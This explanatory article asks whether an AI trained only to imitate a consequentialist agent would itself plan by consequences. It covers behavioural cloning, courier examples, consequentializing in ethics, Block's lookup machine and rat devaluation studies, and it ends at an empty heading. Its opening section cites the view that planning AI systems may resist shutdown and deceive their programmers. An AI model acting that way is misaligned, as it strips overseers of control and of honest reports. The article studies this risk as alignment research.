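# Whether an AI trained only to imitate a consequentialist agent would itself become consequentialist

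## Consequentialist agents, rule-following agents and training by imitation

Imitation training builds an AI system from records of what another agent, the demonstrator, did. A developer collects situations and the choices the demonstrator made in them, then adjusts a model until it gives those choices high probability. Once the model starts acting on its own predictions, it is called the imitator. Training scores the model only on how closely it matches the demonstrator's choices and never rewards it for good results.

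Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, call an agent consequentialist if it chooses actions by predicting what they will lead to. They disagree about whether an AI trained only to imitate such an agent would become consequentialist too. The safety of designs based on imitation depends partly on the answer. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, traces worrying strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domain. The entry lists imitation among the proposals for avoiding this, with the system copying a reference human as closely as it can instead of selecting actions by their consequences. If copying a consequentialist produces another consequentialist, that proposal is less of a safeguard than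 it seems. Someone who trains a system on the choices of a scrupulous rule-follower has the opposite worry, that the system may learn to reproduce the choices without adopting the rules.

### Consequentialist agents

A consequentialist agent predicts the outcomes of the actions open to it, ranks those outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest-ranked outcome. Arbital illustrates this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that prefers outcomes with more paperclips. Suppose someone infers that this machine would improve its own intelligence if it could. The inference holds only if the machine can forecast what happens if it does and if it doesn't, forecasts more paperclips if it does, prefers more paperclips, and outputs the action with the better forecast. If it couldn't foresee the effects of self-improvement, for example, it would have no reason to begin.

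Forecasts are usually uncertain, and then a bare ranking won't do. An agent choosing between a safe modest outcome and a gamble on a better one has to know *how much* better, so it needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The choice then takes this form:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid s, a)\, U(o)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $P(o \mid s,a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, an internal representation it can use to work out the effects of actions. The utilities represent its goals. A planner sums the probability-weighted utilities for each action and compares the totals.

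An agent doesn't need grand ambitions to be consequentialist. Arbital notes that a chess program that searches far ahead in the game is a consequentialist within chess. Unlike the program, people can follow a chain of effects from one domain into another. For example, a chess move can win a game, which wins a tournament, which brings in prize money, which pays for a rental car to drive to the shop for milk.

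The definition excludes systems that only behave *as if* they had predicted something. Natural selection produced spiders whose webs catch prey, without anything ever predicting that they would. A program trained by trial and error to play the video game Pong may repeat moves that won before, with no model of how the paddle affects the ball. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. The difference shows when the environment changes. Human genes were selected in a world without birth control, and natural selection did not respond when people started to use it. An agent that forecast the effect of contraception on its number of descendants could have responded at once.

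Consequentialism has an older meaning in ethics, separate from its use in alignment. There it is the view that the rightness of an act (or some other normative property) depends only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* says that most defenders of this view offer it as a criterion of what is right, not as a method for making decisions. Jeremy Bentham, who devised a calculus of pleasures and pains, did not expect anyone to run through it before every moral judgment. The encyclopedia gives the example of an investor who judges investments by their total return but may choose better by buying an index fund than by trying to estimate returns. A convinced utilitarian could likewise get through most days on habit and rules of thumb and hardly be a consequentialist agent in the alignment sense, whereas the chess program is one even though it has no ethical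 views.

### Rule-following agents

A rule-following agent permits or excludes an action because of the kind of action it is, regardless of the outcomes the agent predicts. Moral theories based on such rules are called deontological. Rawling's *Deontology* calls the strictest rules absolute constraints. For example, an absolute constraint against killing an innocent person forbids it even if it would prevent several other killings. Threshold constraints give way when enough is at stake, such as when thousands of lives depend on breaking them.

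Organisation theorists describe rule-following as a decision procedure in its own right. The Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following* summarises James March's 1994 account, in which decision makers ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They do not directly consider expected consequences. A clerk who refuses an application because the deadline has passed is deciding in this way, and would refuse it even if the applicant were brilliant.

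A pure rule-follower does not need $U$ in the formula above, but it may still need a little of $P$. To apply a rule against killing, for example, the agent has to foresee that pulling a certain lever would kill someone. It uses that prediction only to classify the act, not to compare results. Threshold constraints require more, because the agent has to estimate how bad the alternative is before it knows whether the rule still binds, and making that estimate is part of what a consequentialist does.

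Consequentialist and rule-following agents act alike far more often than textbook dilemmas suggest. Rawling discusses a sophisticated consequentialist who regards killing innocents to quell riots as bad in itself and wants as little of it as possible. In ordinary circumstances, neither this person nor the rule-follower kills. They would act differently only in a far-fetched case where one such killing was the only way to prevent many others. This is a problem for imitation training because records of conduct mostly cover ordinary circumstances, in which the two agents act alike.

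The distinction between consequentialist and rule-following agents is easier to defend when it is drawn between computations than when it is drawn between principles. Some writers doubt that it is real. The forum post *There is no sharp boundary between deontology and consequentialism* points out that "choose the action with the highest expected utility" is itself a rule, and that a person who relies on rules of thumb because she knows she is bad at evaluating outcomes is reasoning as a consequentialist. Both observations are correct, and they show that the labels can't be read off the wording of a principle. But an agent can't apply the rule about expected utility without forecasting outcomes and comparing them, so any agent that applies it is consequentialist, whatever we call the principle. The person in the second example weighed consequences when she adopted her rules of thumb but doesn't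 weigh them when she applies one, so it makes sense to consider those occasions separately.

People both weigh consequences and follow rules. In *Elaborating the "New Institutionalism"*, March and Olsen (2005) argue that members of institutions mostly act to fulfil roles and identities instead of calculating expected consequences. They add that the two logics coexist, and that which one dominates under which conditions is an open research question. A model trained on human choices is therefore trained on a mixture, and the records seldom show which procedure produced which choice. An artificial agent could also be mixed. In an Alignment Forum discussion titled *context dependent consequentialism*, one participant thought that a system which pursues outcomes under constraints that override its planning could exist and be stable. The same participant expected getting the constraints into an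 AI to be about as hard as getting the outcome goals in.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation training is behavioural cloning, which dates from the late 1980s, when a system called ALVINN learned to map camera images directly to driving commands. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the method formally. The method trains a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is a function that takes a situation $s$ and returns a probability for each possible action $a$.

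1. The developer records the demonstrator at work, which gives a list of pairs $(s_1, a_1), \ldots, (s_N, a_N)$. The list contains situations and actions, and no rewards.
2. The developer fits a model to the list by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so as to make the following average as small as possible:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

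3. The developer puts the model in the demonstrator's place. In each new situation the model produces its probabilities, the system draws an action at random according to them, and it carries that action out.

The quantity in step 2 is the logarithmic loss. It is zero when the model gave the recorded action a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose a delivery driver comes to the same junction on a hundred evenings that look alike in the records, and takes the ring road on eighty of them and the road through town on twenty. A model that gives each road a probability of one half has an average loss of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the ring road 99% does worse, at about 0.93, because its loss is very high on the twenty evenings when the driver went through town. A model that gives the roads 80% and 20% has the lowest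 possible loss, about 0.50. Minimising this loss therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the demonstrator's frequencies, including the frequency of odd choices and mistakes.

With enough records, the best-fitting policy is the demonstrator's policy, at least in situations that the records cover and provided that the model is flexible enough to represent it. Foster and colleagues call this flexibility condition realisability. They also stress that their analysis does not assume the demonstrator's policy is a good one. A policy here is a function from situations to probabilities. The function, and therefore the loss, is the same whether the demonstrator arrived at 80% by forecasting traffic or by following a rule about weekdays.

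The move from step 2 to step 3 turns a predictor into an actor without changing its weights. During fitting, the model's output was a forecast, such as "the driver will probably take the ring road", and the developer compared it with what the driver did. During use, the system treats the same output as a decision and turns the wheel. The situations the model faces now result from its own earlier actions rather than the demonstrator's driving, and those actions can take it to places where the demonstrator never went.

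Training by imitation is much more common than the number of self-described imitation-learning researchers suggests. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that it was already a dominant way of training machine-learning systems, since object-recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He named reinforcement learning as the main exception, in which the developer scores the results of the system's own actions and makes high-scoring actions more likely.

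### What an imitator might inherit

A successful imitator might acquire the demonstrator's behaviour, decision procedure or goals. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them, so it helps to ask about each separately.

The question about behaviour is whether the imitator takes each action with the same probability as the demonstrator, and over what range of situations. For the delivery driver, does the model take the ring road as often as she does, both on the recorded evenings and on evenings unlike any of them?

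The question about procedure is whether the imitator chooses by a computation similar to the one that produced the recorded choices. If the driver predicts her arrival time by each road and takes the faster one, a model with a similar procedure would also predict the two arrival times and compare them. If a driver avoids the town centre because her employer forbids it, the model might likewise rule out that road because of the kind of road it is, or it might reach the same choice some other way, perhaps by predicting a fine.

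The question about goals arises only if the imitator contains a planner. That planner could rank outcomes by early arrival, as the driver does, or by something that correlated with early arrival in the records.

These three questions can have different answers for the same model. A model might map the hour and the weather straight to a road, without forecasting anything, and still match the driver on every recorded evening. Replacing a computation with a learned shortcut to its answers is called amortisation. Another model might compare the two roads by predicted fuel consumption. If the faster road had always used less fuel, this model would make the driver's choices using the same kind of procedure but with a different goal. A model could also share her procedure without matching her behaviour. If it compares arrival times but forecasts traffic badly, it will often take the wrong road.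 Matching the driver's behaviour in a limited set of situations therefore doesn't show that a model shares her procedure or her goal.

Two published remarks seem to contradict each other on whether an imitator would use a consequentialist procedure. Arbital says that an AI which imitates a human doing consequentialism "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere", but gives no argument for this on the spot. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, says that behavioural cloning lacks explicit planning, and lists this among the reasons it does poorly on tasks that need long chains of reasoning. The survey is describing a training method with no step that installs a planner, which leaves open what a large network might learn to compute during training. Arbital's claim also has a gap, because representing someone's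 planning in order to predict it is not obviously the same as deciding by planning.

Engineers sometimes clone a demonstrator to avoid running its procedure. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that the demonstrator is often a slow algorithm that uses a lot of memory, while the trained copy is a compact network that answers in a fixed time regardless of the problem's size. They describe a network that learned to order jobs on a production line by copying a scheduling algorithm, and then handled much larger instances of the problem. A network that answers in a fixed time can hardly be repeating every step of an algorithm whose running time grows with the problem, though it might still do some planning that takes less computation.

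The survey also distinguishes learning *how* an expert acts from learning *why*. Cloning aims only to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the "why" by inferring a reward function that would explain the expert's recorded choices, then training a system to maximise it. The developer thereby gives the system a stand-in for the expert's goals. Cloning doesn't include this step, so any goals in a cloned system must arise from fitting the recorded behaviour.

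Developers train current language models first by imitation and then by reward. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation, the next word or piece of a word as the action, and whoever wrote the text as the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues treat text generation this way. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report the same order in imitation learning generally, where cloning often provides a reasonable starting policy that other techniques refine. A system trained only to imitate corresponds to a language model at the end of the first stage. The assistants most people use have also been through the second stage, where reward can encourage planning whether or not imitation produced any, so an assistant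 that plans well is weak evidence about what imitation does by itself.

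## How different decision procedures can produce the same behaviour

Imitation training scores only the probabilities a model assigns, so two models that assign the same probabilities in the recorded situations get the same score, even if they work differently. A longer record of behaviour would sometimes reveal the difference, but in other cases no record could, however long.

### What the loss measures

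Write $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mu(s)$ for the share of the records in which situation $s$ occurs. As the number of records grows, the logarithmic loss of a model $\pi$ approaches

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \pi_D(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_D(a \mid s)$ inside the sum splits the loss into two parts:

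$$L(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, H\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \sum_s \mu(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

$H$ is the demonstrator's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_D \log \pi_D$, which measures how unpredictable her choices are. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi_D \log(\pi_D/\pi)$. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's and positive otherwise.

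In the delivery driver example, the lowest possible loss, about 0.50, is the entropy of her choice of road. The rest of each model's loss is divergence, which is 0.19 for the model that gave the roads equal probabilities and 0.43 for the one that was almost sure she would take the ring road. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy depends only on the driver's choices.

A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when it matches the demonstrator in every situation that the records cover. A situation outside the records has $\mu(s) = 0$, so the model's behaviour there does not affect the loss. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, not on how the model computes them. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent over a set of situations if they give the same probabilities to the same actions in each situation. All models that are behaviourally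 equivalent over the recorded situations have the same loss, however many records there are. If training favours one of these models, the cause is something other than the loss, such as the shape of the network or a tendency to settle on simpler functions.

### A courier and two bridges

Suppose a courier has to cross a river on every delivery. The trip normally takes 10 minutes by the north bridge and 14 by the south bridge. She predicts the time by each bridge and takes the quicker one. While the developer is recording her, the north bridge is always clear, so she goes north on every trip in the logs. A model trained to imitate her has zero loss on these logs whether it applies the rule "go north" or predicts both times and picks the smaller.

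Then a jam adds 10 minutes to the northern route, so the trip takes 20 minutes by the north bridge and 14 by the south. The model that compares times goes south, while the model with the rule goes north and arrives six minutes later.

The developer can add trips like this to the logs. The rule "go north" then assigns zero probability to some recorded actions, so its loss is infinite. But a slightly longer rule, "go south if the north bridge is jammed", fits all the old and new trips. This rule fails when a jam adds only 3 minutes, because the north bridge is still quicker.

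| Traffic on the north bridge | Time by north | Time by south | Courier | "Go north" | "Go south if jammed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 14 | north | north | north |
| Jam adding 10 minutes | 20 | 14 | south | north | south |
| Jam adding 3 minutes | 13 | 14 | north | north | south |

Short jams in the logs would rule out that rule too, leaving "go south if the jam adds more than four minutes". This fails once roadworks also delay the south bridge. If a jam adds 6 minutes in the north and roadworks add 5 in the south, the north route takes 16 minutes and the south route takes 19, so the courier goes north but a model following the rule goes south. A better rule is to go south if the northern delay $d_N$ exceeds the southern delay $d_S$ by more than four minutes. It agrees with the courier for every pair of delays, since $10 + d_N > 14 + d_S$ is equivalent to $d_N - d_S > 4$.

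Even this rule differs slightly from what the courier does, because it stores the four-minute difference between the normal times as a fixed number. Suppose a new speed limit raises the normal northern time to 13 minutes. With a 3-minute jam, the northern route now takes 16 minutes and the southern route 14. The courier goes south, but a model with the stored number still goes north because the jam is shorter than four minutes.

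Each batch of trips eliminates some rules, and the remaining ones increasingly resemble a comparison of predicted times, because a rule that accounts for more of the factors that affect travel times must use more of the information a forecast would use. But as long as the logs omit some possible situation, some rule will match the courier in every logged situation and differ from her in that one.

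### A courier who never trespasses

The same problem arises with rule-following demonstrators. Suppose a private lane would save the courier 3 minutes, but its owner is at home during every recorded trip. He stops drivers and complains to their employer, which is as bad for a courier as a 15-minute delay.

One courier stays out of a private lane because she never trespasses. Another stays out because the owner is at home, so taking the lane would gain her 3 minutes and lose her 15. Their logs are identical, and a developer couldn't tell which courier was which however many times he watched them pass the lane. When the owner goes on holiday, only the second courier takes the lane. She would also take it without being certain he was away. If she thinks he is at home with probability $p$, she takes the lane whenever $15p < 3$, or $p$ is below 20%.

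Trips when the owner is away would distinguish these two couriers. If the demonstrator still keeps out of the lane, the owner's complaints aren't what stops her. But a third courier might weigh costs and also dislike trespassing itself as much as a 1,000-minute delay. She keeps out of the lane on every ordinary day, whether or not the owner is there. She still compares outcomes, but ranks them partly by what she herself has done.

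### Rules rewritten as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers call turning a rule into a ranking in this way "consequentializing". Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, a broken promise gets a negative weight that no amount of any other good can offset. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that every plausible non-consequentialist theory can be treated this way.

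The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a religious example. In the original theory, an act is right because it accords with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which the agent breaks one, and requires the agent to produce an outcome that no alternative outranks. Both theories forbid lying, but for different reasons.

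A ranking that treats trespass as very bad doesn't always lead to the same behaviour as a rule against it. Suppose two of the courier's colleagues are about to drive down the lane, and she can stop them only by driving down it herself and blocking the far end. If she wants as few trespasses as possible, she goes in, because one is better than two, whereas a rule-follower stays out. To match the rule-follower, the ranking has to count only the courier's own trespasses. Brown takes the general form of this case from Robert Nozick, who held that rights limit what a person may do in pursuit of good results, even when the good result is that fewer rights are violated.

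Brown denies that every moral theory can be rewritten as a consequentialist one. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that the permitted options are always those with the highest-ranked outcomes. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance. Some of these conditions matter more for imitation than others.

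Agent neutrality requires that the same outcomes are permitted whoever is choosing. The rule against trespass violates this requirement. Given a choice between a world in which only I trespass and one in which only you do, I must choose the second and you must choose the first. Brown thinks that letting the ranking vary from person to person abandons the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that a theory with agent-neutral value is consistent with constraints of this kind. Dougherty (2013), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, likewise argues that deontologists and consequentialists need not disagree about which acts are permitted. This dispute matters little for a model trained on one courier, because the model only has to reproduce her choices, and a ranking by "my own trespasses" can do that whether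 or not it counts as a theory of the good.

The condition of no moral dilemmas requires that at least one option is always permitted. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate this condition, since a person may be unable to obey them all at once. Such a dilemma would not appear in a log of behaviour. A courier who is in the wrong whatever she does will still do something, even if she only stops the van, and the log will contain that action.

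The records could show whether a decision procedure satisfies dominance, which requires that if option $x$ is permitted and option $y$ is forbidden in one situation, then $y$ is forbidden in every situation in which $x$ is available. Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is satisficing, which permits any option that is good enough. A satisficing courier might accept any route up to 25% longer than the quickest available, and choose at random among the acceptable ones. If the routes take 12 and 14 minutes, the limit is 15 minutes, so she sometimes takes each. If a 10-minute route opens, the limit falls to 12.5 minutes, so she sometimes takes the 12-minute route but never the 14-minute one. No fixed ranking of the routes can produce these choices, because it would have to rank the two older routes equally before the new one opened and unequally afterwards.

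A developer who found this pattern would know that the courier was not maximising over a fixed ranking. The developer couldn't conclude that the courier was ignoring outcomes, because she has to predict the travel times to apply her 25% margin. A log that satisfies dominance is no evidence of planning, since "go north" satisfies it too.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* argues that even Kantian and Aristotelian ethics can't be rewritten as forms of consequentialism without losing some of their verdicts or emptying consequentialism of content. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier and others hold that two theories that agree about every possible act are the same theory in different notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different notations for temperature. This is more plausible for theories than for agents. A courier who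 forecasts and ranks outcomes performs steps that a rule-following courier doesn't, and she can make mistakes in those steps even if the two would agree about every correctly described case.

### Consequentialists who decide by rules

A person may also care about consequences without thinking about them on most days. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He follows the advice, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better, but he would have given up the new attitude if it hadn't helped.

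Railton says that such a person meets a counterfactual condition. He doesn't always act for the sake of the goal, but he wouldn't act as he does if doing so were incompatible with it. In Railton's moral example, Juan does things for his wife Linda because he loves her, without calculating the general good. But he would try to lead a different sort of life if he came to think that this one was morally indefensible. Railton contrasts people like this with the subjective consequentialist, who tries at each choice to work out which available act would most promote the good.

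The tennis player behaves the same on court as someone who has never cared about winning, but only the tennis player would reconsider if devotion to the game stopped producing good results. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) treat this kind of condition as important even when it isn't triggered. They argue against Railton that the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, so moving consequentialism from a person's motives into those conditions doesn't solve the problem about friendship.

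The dormant condition matters for imitation because it may not appear in the training records. Suppose the courier compared the two bridges carefully one spring and adopted the rule "north, unless the radio reports a long delay", which she reviews every year. If a developer records her only in January, the logs will show her following the rule but not reviewing it. A model trained on those logs could match her on every recorded day and still keep using the north bridge after a faster crossing opened, because it had learned her rule but not the consequentialist reasoning she uses to review it.

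### Agreement in every situation

In all these cases the two procedures differ on some trip, and a developer who knew which one could record it to tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would remove this option. He was attacking the view that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever someone types. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

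Block describes a machine that can hold any conversation for an hour by taking its replies from a list its programmers prepared. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. So a system's behaviour, including how it would have answered other questions, does not settle whether it is intelligent. Block notes that the machine could pass a longer test if the programmers prepared a longer list.

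A clerk could write a table of this kind for the courier too. If the delay on each of two bridges is a whole number of minutes from 0 to 30, there are 961 combinations, and the clerk could write the quicker bridge beside each one. A model that looks up the answer in the table picks the same bridge as the courier in all 961 cases, but it doesn't compare predicted times, because the clerk did that in advance.

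With ten bridges the table would need about 820 trillion entries, whereas a planner would still need only ten predictions and a search for the smallest. Block considered the same objection to his machine. He started from an estimate of about $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. He calculated that an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences would then require $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence *is*.

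That reply works as an objection to a definition, but it is of limited help in working out what a trained network is doing, because networks have a finite number of weights and can't store tables of that size. Block's machine proves that identical behaviour doesn't logically imply a shared procedure, but it leaves open whether anything small enough to build could match a planner over a very wide range of situations without planning.

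Block discussed a definition of intelligence that would exclude his machine by requiring a system to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources it uses. He pointed out that anyone who adopts this definition has already accepted that internal processing matters. He also described another machine, which would compute the paths of all the particles in your body and so type whatever you would have typed. In his view, when you were thinking about philosophy, it would only be calculating trajectories. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects the original argument. It argues that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. That objection doesn't apply to the courier's table, because the table is constructed to match her behaviour.

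### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Someone who knew exactly what the courier would do in every situation might hope at least to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. They use "planner" very broadly, for any function from rewards to policies, including one that ignores the rewards it is given. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if

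$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$ completely can predict everything the person does. Yet for every reward function, there is a planner (a function from rewards to policies) that produces $\pi$, because the planner $p$ can simply return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Observing the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Some of the compatible pairs are familiar from the courier's case. In one, her planner returns the same choices whatever she wants, much as the clerk's table would. In another, each action earns a reward of 1 if it is the one she takes in that situation and 0 otherwise, and she picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This resembles a rule-follower who does the prescribed thing because it is prescribed. In a third, she wants to arrive as late as possible but reliably picks the worst route for that purpose, which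 produces the same trips as the other two pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't single out the sensible reading of an agent's behaviour, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. They also conjecture that any account of a human that people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, although their case for this is qualitative.

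Unlike in the bridge problem, where each new kind of traffic eliminated some rules, the observer here already has the complete policy but doesn't know how rational the courier is. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observers must make what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

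A developer who only wants to clone the courier can ignore this difficulty, because cloning requires her policy $\pi$ but not her reward function $R$. The difficulty matters when someone asks what the clone is trying to achieve. Answering "whatever the courier was trying to achieve" doesn't identify a goal, because her logs don't determine what hers was. The theorem does not apply to other kinds of evidence, such as an examination of the network's internal computations.

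### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists have faced a version of this question for decades. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects food and wants it, or because past rewards have formed a habit of pressing whenever the lever is there. During training, both produce the same behaviour.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated them by changing how much the rats wanted the food. The design has three stages:

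1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive another kind of food that arrives whether they press or not.
2. With no lever present, the experimenters make one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection that causes illness. For some rats this is the food they earned by pressing. For the others it is the free food.
3. The lever returns, and the experimenters count the presses. Pressing now produces no food.

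A rat that presses a lever out of habit should keep pressing even after it develops an aversion to the food it earned, because the aversion doesn't change the link between the lever and pressing. A rat that presses to get the food should press less, but only if the aversion is to the food it earned. Rats with an aversion to the earned food did press less than rats with an aversion to food they were given without pressing.

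The last stage must withhold the food because, if pressing still delivered it, the rats could learn from experience that pressing led to something unpleasant, and a habit could also fade that way. Without new food, the rats can adjust only by combining what they learned about the lever with what they learned separately about the food. The rats with an aversion to the free food serve as a comparison because they were just as ill.

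The effect of devaluation depends on how much training comes first. In a follow-up experiment published in 1982, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, while rats that had made 500 did not. Both groups had behaved the same way for the same food during training. Longer practice had apparently replaced a choice based on the outcome with a stored response, which in a machine would be called amortisation.

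The same test can be applied to the courier's imitator. Suppose the southern route uses less fuel, and the customer announces that he will now pay for the lowest fuel consumption instead of speed. A model that predicts the results of each route and can adopt the new goal should go south on the next trip, while one that has stored "north when the bridge is clear" should still go north. The developer has to run the test before training the model on any demonstrations made after the announcement, for the same reason that the experimenters withheld the food.

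Either result could be misread. A model that keeps going north might contain a planner whose goal the announcement didn't affect, such as a smooth ride. A model that turns south might have stored that response from training data in which couriers switched routes after similar announcements. The test is most informative when nothing like the change appears in the demonstrations, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet's text.

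Devaluation also needs one of the assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, namely that illness makes a food less attractive. Without it, a perverse rat that dislikes the food at first, comes to like it after the illness and always acts against its own wishes would produce the same number of presses. Hardly anyone would take this rat seriously, but they would reject it because of a background belief about animals, not because of the number of presses.

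### How sharp the boundary is

We can use these cases to test the claim in *There is no sharp boundary between deontology and consequentialism* that the two can't be cleanly separated. The post responds to people who expect networks to learn rules because rules are simpler than plans. It argues that simplicity depends on who is deciding, since a system that can design workable hundred-step plans may find a five-step plan as easy as a person finds a rule of thumb.

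The title is correct as a claim about behaviour over a limited set of situations. "Go north" and "take the quicker bridge" led to the same choices until the first jam. The claim also gives some reason not to classify whole agents as one type or the other. The rule with the stored difference of four minutes accounts for current delays on both bridges, as a planner would, but it can't respond to a new speed limit. Calling a model that uses this rule simply a rule-follower or simply a consequentialist would be arbitrary.

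Consequentializing also blurs the distinction between ranking outcomes and following a rule. The ranking described earlier counts only the courier's own trespasses. If trespassing on the lane today is the only way to collect a permit without which she will trespass on five deliveries next week, she drives down the lane to keep her total low, whereas the rule-follower doesn't. The ranking can be made to match the rule-follower's behaviour again if it counts only a trespass committed in the act she is now choosing. But then her decision depends only on whether the act is a trespass, not on her predictions about next week, so her ranking of outcomes has become a rule against trespassing.

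A more definite question is whether a particular choice would have changed if the agent had predicted a different result, or had valued that result differently, with everything else the same and no further training. With respect to the food, the answer was yes for the rats with 100 rewarded presses and no for those with 500. The answer can also vary between outcomes for the same agent. A courier might respond to any change in travel time, ignore fuel use, and refuse to enter the lane whatever result she predicted. She would be consequentialist about travel time but follow a rule against trespassing, and a model trained on her deliveries could share both of these traits, only one, or neither.

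## Whether a good imitator must contain a planner

Arbital gave no argument for its remark that an AI imitating a consequentialist human must represent consequentialism somewhere. The most natural argument concerns size. Block's lookup machine would need more entries than the universe has particles, so a network small enough to build has to get its answers some other way, and planning is an obvious candidate. The argument runs as follows:

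1. A competent planner's choices depend on many facts at once, because each fact changes what the planner predicts.
2. Storing a separate answer for every combination of facts takes too much room. A model of effects, plus a search through them, takes little.
3. Training favours compact solutions that also work on new cases.
4. A good enough imitator of a planner therefore contains a planner.

### Tables and planners

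Suppose the courier can reach a customer by a northern or a southern route, which normally take equally long. Each route has ten streets, any of which may be closed on a given day, and each closure adds a fixed delay. The twenty streets can be open or closed in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a table needs an answer for each one. A planner needs only the twenty delays. It adds up the delays from the closed streets on each route and takes the route with the smaller total. As with the bridges earlier, the difference grows with each added street.

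With twenty streets, a network with billions of weights could easily store the whole table, since each answer is a single bit and the total is about 131 kilobytes. But the developer would have too few records to fill it. A courier who made ten deliveries every day would need at least 287 years to meet every combination, and a model that stored only the trips it had seen would have no answer for most combinations. So the argument already depends on how a model generalises from few examples, while storage would become a limit only with many more streets.

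### Short rules that make no forecasts

A network could also use a short rule that never predicts an outcome. Suppose the closures on each route add 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, up to 512 seconds for the main road. A model could compare the two main roads first. If exactly one is closed, it takes the route whose main road is open. Otherwise, it continues down the pairs of streets in order of delay until it finds a difference, and it goes north if there is none. Each delay is longer than all the smaller ones combined, so the first difference determines which route is quicker. This rule agrees with the planner in all 1,048,576 cases, if the planner also goes north when the routes tie.

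A model that uses only half of the rule, checking the five largest pairs and otherwise going north, disagrees with the courier in 15,872 cases (1.5%) and never arrives more than 31 seconds later than the planner. This is amortisation with a small loss of accuracy. Most people would call this model a good imitator, so the argument needs a numerical threshold for "good enough", which it lacks.

The rule works unusually well with these delays. If the delays were similar in size, several smaller ones could outweigh the largest, and a model would have to do something closer to adding them up. The rule also fails when the delays themselves change. Suppose a new diversion raises the delay for closing the second-largest street from 256 seconds to 600. The planner only has to update that number, but the rule still checks the main road first, so it goes wrong when the northern main road and the southern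 second street are the only closures. The argument is therefore stronger when the demonstrations vary both the facts, such as which streets are closed, and their effects, such as the delay each closure causes.

### What gradient descent rewards

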